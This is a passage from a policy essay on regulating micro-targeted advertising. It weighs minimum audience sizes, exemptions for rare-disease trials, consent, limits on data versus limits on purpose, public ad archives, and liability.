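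Under a minimum group size of 1,000, an advertiser could not show a village of 400 people an advertisement about its own bus service without also paying to reach 600 people elsewhere. The legislature could exempt audiences that consist of everyone in an official area, such as a parish. It would have to define those areas itself, because an advertiser allowed to set the boundaries could draw one around a clinic.

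The problem is harder for rare diseases. If a disease affects one person in 50,000, a country of 50 million has about 1,000 patients, and some of them won't use the platform. A hospital recruiting for a drug trial could never advertise to them alone. It would have to advertise to a much larger group and spend nearly all of its money on people without the disease. Lowering the minimum to 20 would help the hospital, but it would also help an insurer find those patients, who are easy to single out because they are so few.

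Tutoring and medical advice work best when the AI system tailors its responses to the individual. The revised clause allows this because it covers only advertisements. A broader rule would need to exempt messages that the recipient requested, and the exemption should cover only what they requested. For example, if a student asks for help with fractions, the exemption shouldn't allow the tutor to use their mistakes to sell them a more expensive course.

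### Rules that don't depend on a count

Consent solves several of these problems. Twenty patients could agree to hear about drug trials, and the bookshop's customers could agree to receive its offers. The property developer could not target the councillor, who would not agree. The main weakness of consent is that people often accept terms without reading them. A lender might collect consent on a loan application and use it years later, which is why the EU requires consent for political advertising to be given separately.

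Limits on data are easier for a platform to apply than limits on purpose, because the platform can remove a targeting option. The EU's Digital Services Act, which Zard, Goga and colleagues discuss in comments to the EDPB, already prohibits online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data. But Merino and colleagues reached single LinkedIn members using only their location and professional skills, neither of which is normally sensitive. Limits on purpose, such as Anthropic's ban on voter targeting, apply to any type of data, but they require someone to work out what the sender is trying to achieve.

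A public archive lets journalists and researchers find advertisements that a platform should have refused. The EU opened a pilot archive for political advertisements on 12 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) notes that using it is voluntary. An archive would be harder to search if AI wrote thousands of versions of each advertisement. It could also do harm, because publishing an advertisement about the councillor's debts would reveal them to everyone.

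Liability gives companies a reason to obey any of these rules. The European Union allows fines up to the highest level in the GDPR for breaches of the targeting rules. Fines would do little to deter a stalker using a false name.

### Keeping a minimum as one layer

Archives and liability work mainly after an advertisement has appeared, and they depend on someone noticing a problem. A person who is targeted individually may never realise it. A platform can enforce a minimum group size automatically before delivery, without knowing the sender's motive or relying on the target to complain.

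A minimum can also support stronger protections. Urania has a formal privacy guarantee, but still uses a threshold to skip small clusters. A larger minimum was the best remedy for the one unexpected result in the audit of Anthropic's data.

The legislature could let separate, explicit consent override the minimum. A hospital could then write to 20 patients who had signed up for news of drug trials. The property developer would still have to show the same advertisement to at least 1,000 people, including the councillor.
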